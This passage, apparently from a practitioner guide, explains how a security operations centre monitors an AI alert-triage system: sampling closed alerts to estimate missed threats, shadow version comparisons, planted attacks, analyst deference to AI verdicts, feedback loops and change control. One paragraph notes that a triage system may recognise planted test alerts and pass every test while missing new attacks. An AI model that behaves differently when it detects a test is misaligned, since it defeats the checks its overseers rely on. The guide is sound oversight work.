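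After the permissive shift, the SOC sees fewer confirmed threats and far fewer overrides. But it would also see 83 confirmed threats in a quieter week if the system caught 95% of 87 threats, and a better detection rule could explain the drop in false escalations. Override data alone can't rule out either explanation because they cover only the top two rows.

A SOC that adjusts its system only in response to overrides will regularly learn of false escalations but almost never of misses, so its adjustments will tend to make the system escalate less readily.

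### Drawing a sample of closed alerts

The remedy is to have analysts investigate some closed alerts, chosen by a random procedure:

1. List every alert the system closed in the period.
2. Give each alert a probability of selection. It can differ between alerts but must never be zero, since the sample says nothing about alerts that could not enter it.
3. Draw the sample with a random number generator, and store each alert's selection probability with it.
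4. Have analysts investigate the selected alerts, preferably without seeing the system's verdict.
5. Weight the results by the selection probabilities to estimate the total number of missed threats.

The investigation has to be a full one. Tsegai and colleagues point out that many alerts are benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that environment. An analyst can recognise these only by checking the local context.

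In a simple random sample, every closed alert has the same chance of being selected. The result is easy to interpret, but common alert types take up most of the reviews. A stratified sample groups the alerts, for example by type, and draws from each group separately, so analysts always see some alerts of every type, including rare ones.

A SOC can also sample more heavily from closed alerts where a miss is more likely or would do more harm. If the system produces a score, the SOC can review more of the alerts just below the threshold. If it doesn't, reviewers can use other clues, such as searches that returned nothing or verdicts that vary between runs. Alerts about important assets, such as the servers that manage passwords, also deserve extra reviews. Low-scoring alerts still need some reviews, because the system can give a real attack a low score.

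In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Amazon researchers Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) measured how much reviewing such designs can save. Using six datasets with known answers, they repeatedly simulated a reviewer who could check only a few cases. Their method divides the cases into groups and, within each group, favours those whose scores suggest a likely error. In several tests, the chance of selection was proportional to the square root of the score, so a case with a score of 0.36 was six times as likely to be selected as one with a score of 0.01.

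The most relevant dataset was a proprietary set of 342,035 cases, of which the model got 0.44% wrong. Random sampling would need about 2.6 times as many reviews to match the precision of 500 reviews chosen by stratification alone, 4.2 times as many to match weighting by score alone, and 6.3 times as many to match the combination. The gains depend on how well the score predicts errors. On a small breast cancer dataset, weighting by score alone was slightly less efficient than random sampling, though the combination was still more efficient.

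Designs can also adapt as results come in. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) describes a method that updates the selection probabilities after each set of labels and is meant for cases as rare as one in a million. In tests on images of handwritten digits, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro found an adaptive method somewhat more efficient than their own. The drawback is that a SOC has to record the selection probabilities for every draw, because they keep changing.

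### Turning an uneven sample into a miss rate

If reviewers look harder at some alerts than at others, the share of threats in the sample will differ from the share among all closed alerts. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this:

estimated missed threats = Σ (1 ÷ πᵢ), summed over the reviewed alerts that turned out to be threats

estimated miss rate = estimated missed threats ÷ (estimated missed threats + threats escalated)

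Here πᵢ is the probability that alert i was sampled. If reviewers check one in ten alerts in a group, each threat they find there counts as ten missed threats, since on average nine others like it went unchecked.

Suppose the SOC divides its 9,410 baseline closures into three groups and reviews 501 of them:

| Group | Closed | Reviewed | Weight (1 ÷ π) | Threats found | Estimated missed threats |
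|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 480 | 240 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Other alerts on important assets | 1,030 | 103 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Everything else | 7,900 | 158 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9,410 | 501 | | 3 | 14 |

The system escalated 95 threats, so the estimated miss rate is 14 ÷ 109, or about 13%. Without the weights, the SOC would scale the 3 threats found in 501 reviews up to about 56 missed threats and overestimate the miss rate at 37%.

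Even the weighted estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 10 missed threats, mostly because of the single missed threat found on an important asset. In the last group, finding no threats in 158 reviews is still consistent with as many as 150 misses, and finding one would have added 50 to the estimate. Concentrating reviews on suspicious closures makes misses easier to find but leaves the SOC less certain about the other closures.

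### How many reviews it takes

In the worked example, threats make up about 0.05% of closed alerts at baseline (5 of 9,410) and 0.17% after the permissive shift (17 of 9,818). A random sample of 500 closed alerts a week would contain on average 0.27 threats at baseline and 0.87 after the shift. Analysts would find no threats in 77% of baseline weeks and 42% of weeks after the shift, so a week with no threats found is only weak evidence that the system hasn't shifted.

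When reviewers find no threats in n randomly chosen closed alerts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence, for the share of all closed alerts that are threats. For 500 reviews the limit is 0.6%, so there could be as many as about 56 missed threats a week, more than three times the number after the permissive shift.

The SOC needs to review about 4,600 randomly chosen closed alerts to tell the two states apart. If it raises an alarm when six or more of them are threats, it has about a 4% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the shift. At 500 a week, the reviews take about nine weeks, during which the more permissive system misses about 110 additional threats. This calculation assumes that the SOC already knows its baseline rate. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample, it needs roughly 9,700 reviews in each period, which is more alerts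 than the system closes in a week.

Showing that a system misses few threats takes even more reviews. Ndichu and colleagues report that production systems that filter alerts typically aim for a miss rate below 2%. With 100 threats a week, that means missing fewer than two threats among some 9,400 closed alerts. To show this with 95% confidence, the SOC would have to review about 14,000 closed alerts and find no threats.

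Security companies describe samples that are much smaller, or too imprecise for this purpose. Several companies borrow from ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting batches of manufactured goods, which sets how many items to inspect and how many defects to allow. Peters and Hencinski (2021), in *How to measure SOC quality*, describe how the security company Expel applied it to analysts' work. Inspectors checked 20 of about 500 alerts a day and accepted the day's work if they found no more than four defects. With those limits, the work would pass about 96% of the time even if analysts handled one alert in ten badly. Such a check can catch sloppy work, but not a rise in missed threats from 0.05% to 0.17%.

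*Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) reports that analysts at Intezer, an AI triage vendor, review a random 5% of all alerts and measure quality with a margin of error below two percentage points. This is useful for measuring overall accuracy, but the margin is more than ten times the share of threats among closed alerts after the permissive shift. Dropzone AI says it uses the same manufacturing standard to track the share of threats its system catches, but gives no sample sizes or results.

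Bortoluzzi (2026), in *AI Analyses in the SOC*, describes a more targeted scheme at the security provider InfoGuard. Each week, software randomly selects AI-assisted cases, with a separate quota for each combination of sensor type and criticality, and picks critical cases much more often. Under Bortoluzzi's inspection rules, reviewers check more cases when batches fail and fewer when quality stays high. Checking fewer cases is risky for closed alerts, because a run of small samples is likely to contain no missed threats even after a permissive shift. The SOC would then review fewer alerts when it needs to review more.

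A second AI system can screen every closed alert. PwC says SOC teams usually check about 10% of their tickets, and it offers an agent that reviews all of them. Suppose such an agent flags half of the threats the triage system missed and 2% of the harmless closures. After the permissive shift, it would flag about 205 alerts a week, and analysts who checked them would find eight or nine missed threats, ten times as many as they would find by reviewing 500 closures at random. But the agent may miss the same kinds of threats as the triage system, so the SOC also needs to check a random sample of the closures the agent didn't flag.

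### Comparing two versions on live alerts

When the SOC suspects that a particular update made the system more permissive, it can find the extra missed threats with far fewer reviews. The SOC keeps the old version running in the background on the same live alerts, without acting on its verdicts, and reviews only the alerts that the new version closed but the old one would have escalated. In the worked example, there are 408 of these a week, and they include all 12 additional missed threats.

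D'Amour explains why these are the alerts to review. When one system makes the live decisions and another only gives verdicts in the background, the outcome is unknown wherever the live system's decision hides it and the background system's decision would have revealed it. In triage, those are the alerts that the live version closed and the background version would have escalated. Reviewing them supplies the outcomes missing from the comparison, but it doesn't find the five threats a week that both versions close.

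In security data, many detections can disappear without a fall in the total. *STRAL* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026) compared a classifier that kept learning from new labels with a frozen copy of itself on about 845,000 network alerts. The frozen copy caught 36% of the important alerts and the learning version caught 40%. But the learning version missed 2,328 of the 5,805 important alerts that the frozen copy caught, while catching 3,000 that the frozen copy missed. It also wrongly flagged 2.5 times as many alerts. The experiment replayed recorded alerts, and "important" didn't always mean a confirmed attack.

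If running both versions on every alert is too expensive, the SOC can send a random half of its alerts to each. D'Amour describes a proof by Ben-Michael and colleagues that a randomised trial like this reveals the difference in errors between two live decision processes, even though some outcomes remain unknown. The two halves contain about the same number of threats, so a version that catches fewer must be missing more. In the worked example, the old version would catch about 47 threats a week in its half and the new one about 41. Random variation in the number of threats is large compared with that difference, so the SOC would need about 15 weeks to detect it reliably. The trial also can't show how many threats both versions miss.

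A background copy works only while the old version remains available, which isn't guaranteed for hosted models. Neither method detects a permissive shift caused by new attacker behaviour, since both versions would be processing the same new attacks.

### What Sophos measured with AACT

The fullest published account of checking closed alerts in a working SOC covers AACT, the triage system at Sophos. AACT scores each alert largely by how analysts have recently treated similar ones, and closes those that score below a threshold. Turcotte and colleagues report that it closed 61% of the roughly 3.1 million alerts it processed over six months, or about 1.9 million.

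Turcotte and colleagues send analysts a sample of the alerts below the threshold, with each alert category making up an equal share. Analysts receive these alerts before the system closes them, so they can still respond to any threat they find. From this sample, the group estimated a false negative rate of 1.36%.

The 1.36% reported for the live system could be the share of alerts needing investigation that the system closed, which is the miss rate, or the share of closed alerts that needed investigation. The paper doesn't specify which, but the first reading is more likely because the false negative rate in the group's test on public data is the miss rate. In a related six-month dataset, analysts investigated about 13% of all alerts. If the same was true of the 3.1 million, the first reading implies about 5,800 wrong closures in six months, and the second about 25,700, which would be a miss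 rate of nearly 6%.

The group adds that the figure amounts to less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. The paper doesn't give the number of customers, so this doesn't settle which reading is correct. The first would require more than about 220 customers and the second more than about 990.

It is also unclear whether the estimate corrects for the uneven sample. Of the 4,002 alert categories in the related dataset, 2,246 contained 99.8% of the alerts. If the live sample covered the same categories equally, about 44% of the reviews would go to the remaining categories, which contained only 0.2% of the alerts. Unless the estimate weighted each category by its number of alerts, the 1.36% would be an average across categories rather than across alerts. The paper doesn't report the sample size either, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

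The system can miss an alert and still catch the attack. Investigations in the related dataset contained an average of 5.4 alerts, so the system often has several chances to detect an attack. Turcotte and colleagues report that in all but two cases, the events behind the missed alerts also produced alerts that AACT classified correctly. They attribute both missed incidents to alerts that analysts had mislabelled. Both incidents were discovered through later reports, so the count can't include any that remain undiscovered.

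### Using the reviews for training

The group kept AACT's closures out of the training data. They removed the 728,834 alerts AACT had closed from the related dataset of about 1.2 million, which left 474,034. If they had kept the closures and labelled them harmless, each new model would have learned to repeat the previous model's mistakes. The sampled alerts remain in the training data with analysts' verdicts, so the model still trains on examples of what it would otherwise close.

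Removing the closures also raises the share of alerts that analysts investigated, from about 13% in the full dataset to 34% in what remains. A model trained on the remaining alerts may overestimate how likely an ordinary alert is to need investigation, so the SOC should set the threshold again on a representative sample after each retraining.

How reviewers choose alerts can also affect how readily a retrained system flags them. On the network alerts described above, Ndichu and Ozawa updated the same initial classifier with 2,000 labels, choosing the alerts to label in different ways. When the alerts were chosen at random, the updated classifier caught 70% of important alerts and wrongly flagged 1.0% of the others. When they were the ones nearest the threshold, it caught 41% and wrongly flagged 0.4%. On a second set of alerts, random selection again produced more false flags, although both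 versions caught about 99% of the threats. The timing of the updates could have contributed to these differences. A SOC that begins training on its review sample should therefore treat this as a change to the system and replay its fixed set of alerts before and after.

### Planted attacks and other sources of truth

A SOC can test its triage system without waiting for real threats. It can harmlessly imitate attacks on its own machines, let the detection tools produce alerts, and count how many the triage system escalates. The share it closes is the miss rate for those attacks, and every test counts towards the estimate. With about 40 independent planted attacks, a SOC could detect a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 17% about as reliably as by reviewing 4,600 randomly chosen closed alerts.

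These tests are efficient but biased, because they cover only techniques the SOC knows and has chosen to imitate. A system could keep passing every test while missing a new kind of attack. It may also recognise a test from an account named "test" or a tool that only testers use. The SOC should use ordinary names, vary the details and keep the mix of techniques constant from month to month, so that a change in the result reflects the system and not the tests. It should leave the planted alerts out of the escalation rate and the training data. Turcotte and colleagues likewise removed alerts from test and demonstration customers.

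Other sources have different biases:

| Source | What it shows | Main bias | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted attacks | Miss rate for chosen techniques | Covers only known techniques | Minutes to hours |
| Red-team exercises | Whether an intruder could get past the whole SOC | Few exercises, with related alerts | Days to weeks |
| Incidents traced back to closed alerts | Misses that led to real harm | Covers only discovered attacks | Often months |
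| Customer reports | Mistakes that customers notice | Customers see little of what the system closed | Varies |

In a red-team exercise, specialists try to break into the organisation as a real attacker would. Afterwards, the SOC can compare their record of each step with its own alerts. Some steps will have produced no alert, which is a failure of detection, not triage. For the others, the SOC can check whether the system escalated or closed the alert. Because all the alerts from one exercise come from the same people and tools, exercises are better for finding weaknesses than for estimating a rate.

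After a real incident, the SOC can search for earlier alerts about the same accounts, devices and internet addresses and check whether the system closed any of them. Closed alerts found this way are the most convincing examples of misses, but they exclude attacks that nobody discovered. They also overrepresent attacks that produced other, more obvious alerts, since those attacks are easier to discover.

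Customers can correct mistakes that analysts overlook. At Sophos, they reported most of the wrongly labelled alerts. However, Sophos sends customers the investigations that its analysts open, so customers have more chances to object to an escalation than to a closure. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the closures were right.

### Labels that arrive late

Checking a sampled alert may take a day, but an incident traced back to a closed alert can take most of a year to appear. Wei and colleagues cite IBM's 2025 figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. Until then, the SOC's records list the closed alert as harmless, and recent weeks look better than older ones because fewer of their misses have been discovered.

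The SOC can avoid this illusion by comparing weeks at the same age. Suppose each past week eventually had four traced-back misses, one of which was known after 60 days. After an update, a new week has two known misses at 60 days. The new version seems better if the SOC compares those two misses with the final total of four, but worse if it compares them with the one miss known at the same age.

If a quarter of misses are usually known by day 60, the estimated eventual total from the two known misses is 2 ÷ 0.25, or eight. One week is far too little data to rely on. But if eight known misses were expected across eight such weeks, the probability of seeing 16 or more by chance would be less than 1%.

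This correction assumes that the SOC discovers misses as quickly as before. A new search tool or a large investigation can uncover many old misses at once and make the triage system look worse even though only the search has improved. The SOC should therefore record when and how it discovered each miss, as well as when the system closed the alert.

Software can speed up label collection. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes work by Coombs and colleagues in hospitals, where a language model extracted diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compared them with an imaging system's predictions. Clinical administrators could then investigate the discrepancies. A SOC could similarly extract verdicts from incident reports and match them to alerts the system closed earlier. The review warns that extracted labels can also be wrong, so analysts should check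 a sample before the SOC uses them to judge the triage system.

A closed alert should be labeled "unreviewed" rather than "harmless" until someone has reviewed it. If the alert gets a new label later, the SOC should correct the earlier figures but keep the originals as a record of what it knew at the time. It also needs to keep the evidence long enough to investigate closures that turn out to be wrong. If logs expire after 90 days and an incident surfaces after eight months, analysts may learn that the system closed an important alert but be unable to find out why.

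## Whether analysts' decisions are a stable yardstick

Disagreement rates and reviews of closed alerts both treat the analyst's decision as correct, but analysts can also change how readily they escalate. In the baseline week of the worked example, the system escalates 490 more alerts than the analysts do. That gap would widen to 510 if the analysts began closing 20 threats a week that they used to escalate, or if the system began escalating 20 more harmless alerts a week, and the two-by-two table can't distinguish between these cases.

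Analysts differ in how they judge the same alert, so a new rota can change how often they agree with the system. A team's standards also shift with policy, workload and fatigue. And analysts who see the system's verdict tend to follow it, which can raise agreement even if the system has not improved.

### How often analysts agree on the same alerts

The clearest evidence comes from *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), in which twelve full-time analysts at one European SOC triaged the same six cases from its records. The analysts worked alone for 30 minutes, with their usual tools and no AI. Four cases were false alarms, such as a scheduled vulnerability scan, and two were real threats. Of 72 possible verdicts, 60 were correct, 9 were wrong and 3 were missing.

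The paper lists each analyst's verdicts, so readers can calculate how often two analysts agreed. Across the six cases, 281 of 363 pairs of verdicts (77%) match, and kappa is about 0.5. The analysts who answered were unanimous on only two cases, and on two others a quarter of them disagreed with the rest.

This limits how often a system can agree with individual analysts. A system that always gave the majority verdict would have matched only 60 of the 69 verdicts, or 87%. If a system scores well above that on alerts this hard, the analysts may be following its verdicts. Agreement on routine alerts is probably higher, because the researchers deliberately included difficult cases and allowed about five minutes for each. Even the right answer can be unclear. The paper classes one case, about Windows connectivity checks, as a false alarm but calls it "a true alarm" in a footnote. Most of the outright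 conflicts that Banstola and colleagues examined were similarly open to either verdict.

Other figures measure analysts' consistency less directly. Begimher and colleagues say that second-tier analysts under time pressure typically catch 85–90% of real threats and reject 70–80% of false alarms, but their only stated source is "SOC operational data". At the midpoint of the second range, an analyst would escalate 25% of harmless alerts, and two such analysts working independently would disagree on 37.5% of them. In practice the same alerts often mislead both analysts, so they disagree less than this. In a neighbouring field, *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) had two people review alerts from tools that probe running software for weaknesses. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.97 for one tool and 0.78 for another, so agreement depends on what produces the alerts.

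### How policy, staffing and workload move the standard

Some changes in analysts' decisions are correct. Chen and colleagues describe an indicator of attack, such as a hostile internet address, that analysts escalate until the company blocks it at the edge of its network. After that, they can safely close the same alert. Chen's group therefore treats inconsistent labels as differences in standards, not as errors. When monitoring shows that the agent no longer matches analysts' decisions, *REFINE* rebuilds the agent's instructions from the latest decisions and discards older borderline cases, which would tie the agent to an outdated standard.

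Matching the agent to analysts' newest labels keeps it in line with new policy, but also makes it copy any slip in their standards. If analysts begin to close alerts about a certain kind of attack by mistake, those attacks are labeled harmless. A version of the agent that closes the same alerts would still pass *REFINE*'s requirement to catch every threat, because the labels define what counts as a threat. A SOC can guard against this by keeping a dated log of policy changes and investigating any lasting shift in labels that the log doesn't explain.

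Staffing changes can alter the overall confirmation rate even when each analyst's own rate stays the same. Suppose one analyst confirms 20% of escalations as threats, another confirms 12%, and they share the work equally. If the first analyst's share of the work falls to a quarter, the overall rate drops from 16% to 14%. The formula that separates the effect of the alert mix from the system's behaviour can also isolate this staffing effect, with analysts in place of alert types. The SOC must assign alerts at random for this to work, because otherwise the analysts' rates may differ because senior analysts get harder alerts.

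Drift in the system can also affect analysts' decisions. In the worked example, the aggressive shift raises escalations from 590 to 889 a week, so the same staff have a third less time for each one. If they close alerts more hastily as a result, some real threats will be counted as false escalations, and the system will look more aggressive than it is.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The practitioners named time pressure, burnout and fatigue among the reasons people accept AI output without checking it. These are their opinions, and the study didn't measure how fatigue affects triage.

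### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

The practitioners in those interviews rated over-reliance as the greatest risk of using language models in a SOC. Microsoft has measured its effect on triage. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

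- The Control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, without any AI.
- The Blind group (59) saw the emails that Microsoft's agent had flagged first, but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.
- The Aware group (56) saw the same order, together with the agent's verdicts and explanations.

The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono created mistakes by switching some verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email marked "not malicious" and one harmless email marked "malicious." Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Analysts earned more for speed and accuracy, and a correctly identified malicious email counted four times as much as a harmless one.

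Aware analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group. Their F1 score for verdict accuracy was 77% higher (0.93 against 0.53). Both results assume that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts review only the emails it flags, as they do in the product. If one in five emails is malicious, and the agent catches 80% of them and 80% of its warnings are correct, the gain in speed falls to 3.1 times. Most of the gain comes from skipping the emails that the agent does not flag.

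In the trial itself, however, the Aware group judged all 25 emails, which shows how the verdicts influenced them:

| Agent's verdict | Truth | Control group reached the same verdict | Aware group reached the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 48% | 54% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | 65% | 86% |
| Not malicious | Malicious | 17% | 46% |

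The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, so the trial found no sign that analysts accepted "malicious" verdicts without scrutiny. But when the agent wrongly labeled an email harmless, Aware analysts missed the threat 2.7 times as often as Control analysts. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the true difference could be from about 12 to 46 percentage points.

On emails that the agent called harmless, its verdict barely affected how well analysts could tell malicious emails from harmless ones (d′ was about 1.3 for the Control group and 1.2 for the Aware group). But it made them much less ready to call an email malicious, with c rising from about −0.3 to 0.5. This was a reasonable response to being told that 95% of these verdicts were correct. Aware analysts missed more threats than the Control group but judged more of these emails correctly, about 84% compared with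 66%.

The same response makes analysts a poor check on the system. Over the whole queue, the Aware group, which saw the agent's verdicts, agreed with the agent on about 83% of emails. The Control group, which did not see them, agreed with the same agent on about 65%. If analysts reviewed all the alerts closed after the worked example's permissive shift and erred as often as those in the trial, they would recognise about 14 of the 17 missed threats without seeing the verdicts, but only about 9 if they saw them.

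Part of the effect may come from the order of the emails, because the Aware group always saw the wrongly cleared email after the flagged ones. The Blind group's results on that email would help separate the two causes, but Bono compares only the Aware and Control groups here.

Research in other fields is mixed on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work. Microsoft's participants were such experts and had a financial reason to be careful, but they still deferred to "not malicious" verdicts.

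Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with it. Skipping those reviews may be a sensible way to save time, but a SOC still has to review some closed alerts to measure its miss rate, and those reviews are far more informative if the agent's verdict is hidden from the analyst.

### Elastic's rise from 60% to 92%

Elastic, a search and security software company, describes in a blog post how it improved AI triage in its own SOC. It counts an AI verdict as correct if it matches the analyst's reason for closing the case. The share of correct verdicts rose from 60% to 92% after Elastic kept the same model but gave its agents three more sources of information: the instructions attached to each detection rule, personnel data such as whether a user is about to leave the company, and the cases from the same rule that analysts had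 closed in the previous 30 days.

Much of this improvement may be real, because the earlier agents lacked facts that analysts use every day. The same gap also lowered agreement in the university SOC.

But the analysts' behaviour changed too. When correctness was about 60%, they had stopped reading the AI summaries, so they were deciding almost independently of the AI. Now they read the summary first and can close a case in the messaging app Slack with a "Close Case: AI Correct" button, which also fills in the closure notes. An analyst who disagrees has to choose a different reason and write the notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

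The two figures therefore measure different things, because the 60% comes from analysts who mostly ignored the AI and the 92% from analysts who had just read its verdict. In Microsoft's trial, that difference alone accounted for a gap of about 18 points, although emails and security cases differ too much to justify subtracting this from Elastic's 32-point rise. Deference can also grow over time. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that people who find the model reliable "skip the review" once, then repeatedly, until the model makes decisions without anyone noticing.

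Elastic could separate the two explanations by hiding the verdict in a random share of cases until the analyst has decided. If the original 60% was effectively a blind figure, the possible results would mean:

| Agreement, verdict hidden | Agreement, verdict shown | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92% | The system improved by 32 points |
| 78% | 92% | The system improved by 18 points and deference adds 14 |
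| 60% | 92% | Deference accounts for the whole rise |

About 175 cases in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Elastic could also run the old agents on the hidden cases to measure how much the new information helps on identical alerts. Both versions should see only closures older than the alert; otherwise, the history might contain the answer.

### When closures teach the system

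Elastic's agents also learn from the same analyst decisions that Elastic uses to judge them. Elastic's prompt instructs the agent that looks for patterns in past cases that the analyst's closure reason "should be seen as the truth". If the system wrongly calls an attack harmless and a busy analyst accepts the verdict with one click, that closure stays in the rule's history for the next 30 days. When a similar attack occurs, the agent finds a precedent for closing the alert and is more likely to close it. Each repetition strengthens the precedent, while measured agreement between the system and analysts stays high.

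The loop can also correct mistakes. In an example from Elastic, the agent noticed that it had rated earlier alerts from a rule too severely. But if analysts question warnings more readily than all-clears, as Microsoft's trial suggests, most corrections will push the system towards closing alerts. Other systems that learn from analysts seem to carry the same risk, since mislabelled alerts led AACT to miss two incidents.

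Analysts' written explanations may be even less reliable than their verdicts. Moosmann and colleagues also asked their twelve analysts to explain each verdict. Only 22 of the 57 explanations that accompanied a correct verdict identified the actual cause. Elastic's prompt also treats analysts' summaries as the truth, so its agents may learn a wrong explanation even when the verdict is correct.

A SOC can weaken the loop by recording whether the analyst closed each alert without seeing the verdict, after reading it, or with one click. Using only the blind closures as precedents would be safest, but there would be few of them. If analysts decide 5% of cases blind, a rule that fires 50 times a month would produce only two or three precedents a month. A compromise is to let the agents read all past closures but measure and tune the agents only against the blind ones.

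### Blind review of a random share

In a blind review, the SOC hides the AI's verdict, confidence score and summary until the analyst has recorded a decision. It must also hide less obvious clues. If analysts normally see only escalated alerts, an alert's presence in their queue reveals the verdict, so the blind queue should randomly mix escalated and closed alerts.

Hiding the system's verdict until the analyst has decided carries little security risk, because the software then reveals the verdict and reopens the case if the analyst disagreed. The SOC should keep the analyst's first answer for its statistics, even if the analyst later changes it.

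The work that blind reviews add depends on the type of alert. Analysts have to judge escalated alerts anyway, so for those the SOC loses only the help of the summary. In Microsoft's trial, the Aware group got through the whole queue 11% faster than the Control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviews of closed alerts are all extra work. If each takes 15 minutes, 30 a week would take seven and a half hours. If analysts also reviewed 30 escalated alerts blind each week, the SOC would have enough escalations after six weeks to detect a 10-point effect of showing the verdict on those alerts.

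### Second and third reviewers

A blind reviewer can still be wrong. To reduce errors, two analysts can judge each alert independently, with a third settling any disagreement. The verdicts published by Moosmann and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If a SOC drew reviewers at random from those twelve analysts, the share of wrong verdicts would fall from about 13% with one reviewer to about 5%. The first two reviewers would disagree on about 22% of alerts, so each alert would need 2.2 reviews on average. The benefit is smaller when many analysts make the same mistake, because the third reviewer may well make it too.

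For closed alerts, a version with fewer reviews prevents the worst distortion. After the permissive shift, a random sample of 500 closed alerts contains 0.87 threats on average. If reviewers wrongly escalate just 1% of the harmless alerts, they add about five false discoveries, and the estimated number of missed threats rises to almost seven times the true number. Having other analysts check every alert that the first reviewer escalates would remove most of these errors and take about six extra reviews. It wouldn't recover threats that the first reviewer overlooked, so the SOC should also have a second analyst review a random portion of the alerts that the first reviewer didn't escalate.

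Overall agreement is a poor guide when comparing two reviewers, just as it is when comparing the system with its analysts. If two reviewers each escalate five of the 500 alerts and only one alert is on both lists, they agree on 98.4% of the sample but on only one of the nine alerts that either escalated. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* found the same pattern with one tool, where the reviewers agreed on 98.3% of alerts but had a low kappa.

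Written definitions can improve agreement, especially on matters of fact. In *Phishing Codebook* (2024), two people coded features of phishing emails that the researchers had chosen for being easy to recognise, and their average kappa was 0.93. Agreement was still lower on whether the message conveyed urgency, which takes more judgement (kappa 0.80), than on whether the sender used a company's name (0.96).

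### Re-reading old cases

A SOC can check whether its analysts have drifted by asking them to judge the same alerts twice, several months apart, with the original evidence but without seeing earlier verdicts. It can use the fixed set of alerts it keeps for replays. The alerts should be at least several weeks old, so that analysts don't remember them, and should be mixed in with ordinary work.

Both readings should be blind, meaning that analysts don't see the system's verdict. If a new blind reading is compared with the original everyday decisions, the verdict's influence can't be separated from drift. Analysts could also appear to have become more permissive when they hadn't, because some of the original escalations were mistakes that a careful second look would correct.

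Suppose analysts read 200 alerts in January and again in July. They change 18 from "escalate" to "close" and 6 from "close" to "escalate". The mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 1.5%, so the analysts have probably become more permissive. If a change recorded in the SOC's policy log explains 10 of the 18 new closures, the remaining split is 8 to 6, which could easily be due to chance.

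If the same people read the alerts both times, the result shows whether their decisions have changed, but it also includes the effect of turnover if new staff do the second reading. At 15 minutes per alert, each reading takes 50 hours, so most SOCs could do this only once or twice a year. A smaller sample could be checked instead. The second coder for *Phishing Codebook* coded only the last 50 emails, a tenth of the collection, partly to watch for drift.

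### Tracking review time

The time between opening and closing a case is the easiest signal to collect, since most case-management software already records it. If analysts spend less time than before on alerts that the system calls harmless, but just as long on blind reviews, they may be checking the system's verdicts less carefully. Good summaries can also shorten reviews by saving analysts work, so a drop in review time doesn't prove that they are deferring to the system.

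The SOC should track the time analysts spend per case separately for each verdict. In Microsoft's trial, Aware analysts spent 53% more time on each malicious email and 24% less on each harmless one, though the decrease could be due to chance. An average over all emails would have hidden most of this. The share of cases closed within a few seconds is also useful, because nobody can examine the evidence that quickly.

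Speed is an even weaker guide to the quality of an individual analyst's work. One of the three weakest participants in the study by Moosmann and colleagues finished in 18 of the 30 minutes and was very confident, but another struggled with the amount of information on the screen. If managers use review times to judge staff, analysts may leave cases open for longer. The SOC should therefore use review times only to track the team as a whole, and do more blind reviews when times fall while agreement rises.

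## Connecting monitoring to change control

Monitoring helps only if someone acts on the results. When a chart or a replay shows a shift, the SOC has to find out what changed, decide whether to accept the change and, if not, restore an earlier version. Change control is the procedure for proposing, testing, approving, recording and reversing changes. Published tests cover only parts of such a procedure for AI triage, so most of the limits and timings below are calculated from the worked example.

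### What counts as a change

A change is anything that could alter the system's verdict on an alert, the alerts it receives or the standard that analysts apply.

| What changed | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, dated version, and settings such as temperature and reasoning mode |
| Prompt or workflow | Full text or code before and after |
| Threshold or closing rule | Old and new values, and how many recent alerts scored between them |
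| Tools and log sources | Versions, access rights, and the share of searches that fail or return nothing |
| Memory | A copy of the stored cases, and the rule for adding new ones |
| Detection rules | The rule's text, and how many alerts it adds or removes |
| Analysts' policy | Alert types affected, and the old and new instructions |

For every change, the SOC should also record the exact start time, the share of alerts affected, who approved the change and which version to restore if it fails. The engineer should write down the expected effect in advance, such as "a fifth fewer false escalations of login alerts, nothing else". Reviewers can then tell that a drop in malware escalations was not expected.

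The software should attach an identifier for the whole configuration to each verdict, so that the SOC can compare escalation rates by version. Dates alone are often too vague, because a CUSUM chart dates the start of a small shift only roughly, and a SOC that changes something every week would have several possible causes to consider.

Memory needs separate treatment because it can change with every case. The SOC can freeze the live memory and replace it once a week with a newer copy that has passed a replay, instead of approving each new entry.

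### One change from start to finish

Suppose an engineer in the worked example rewrites part of the prompt to reduce false escalations. Although nobody knows it yet, the new version will escalate 4% of harmless alerts instead of 5%, but miss 6% of threats instead of 5%.

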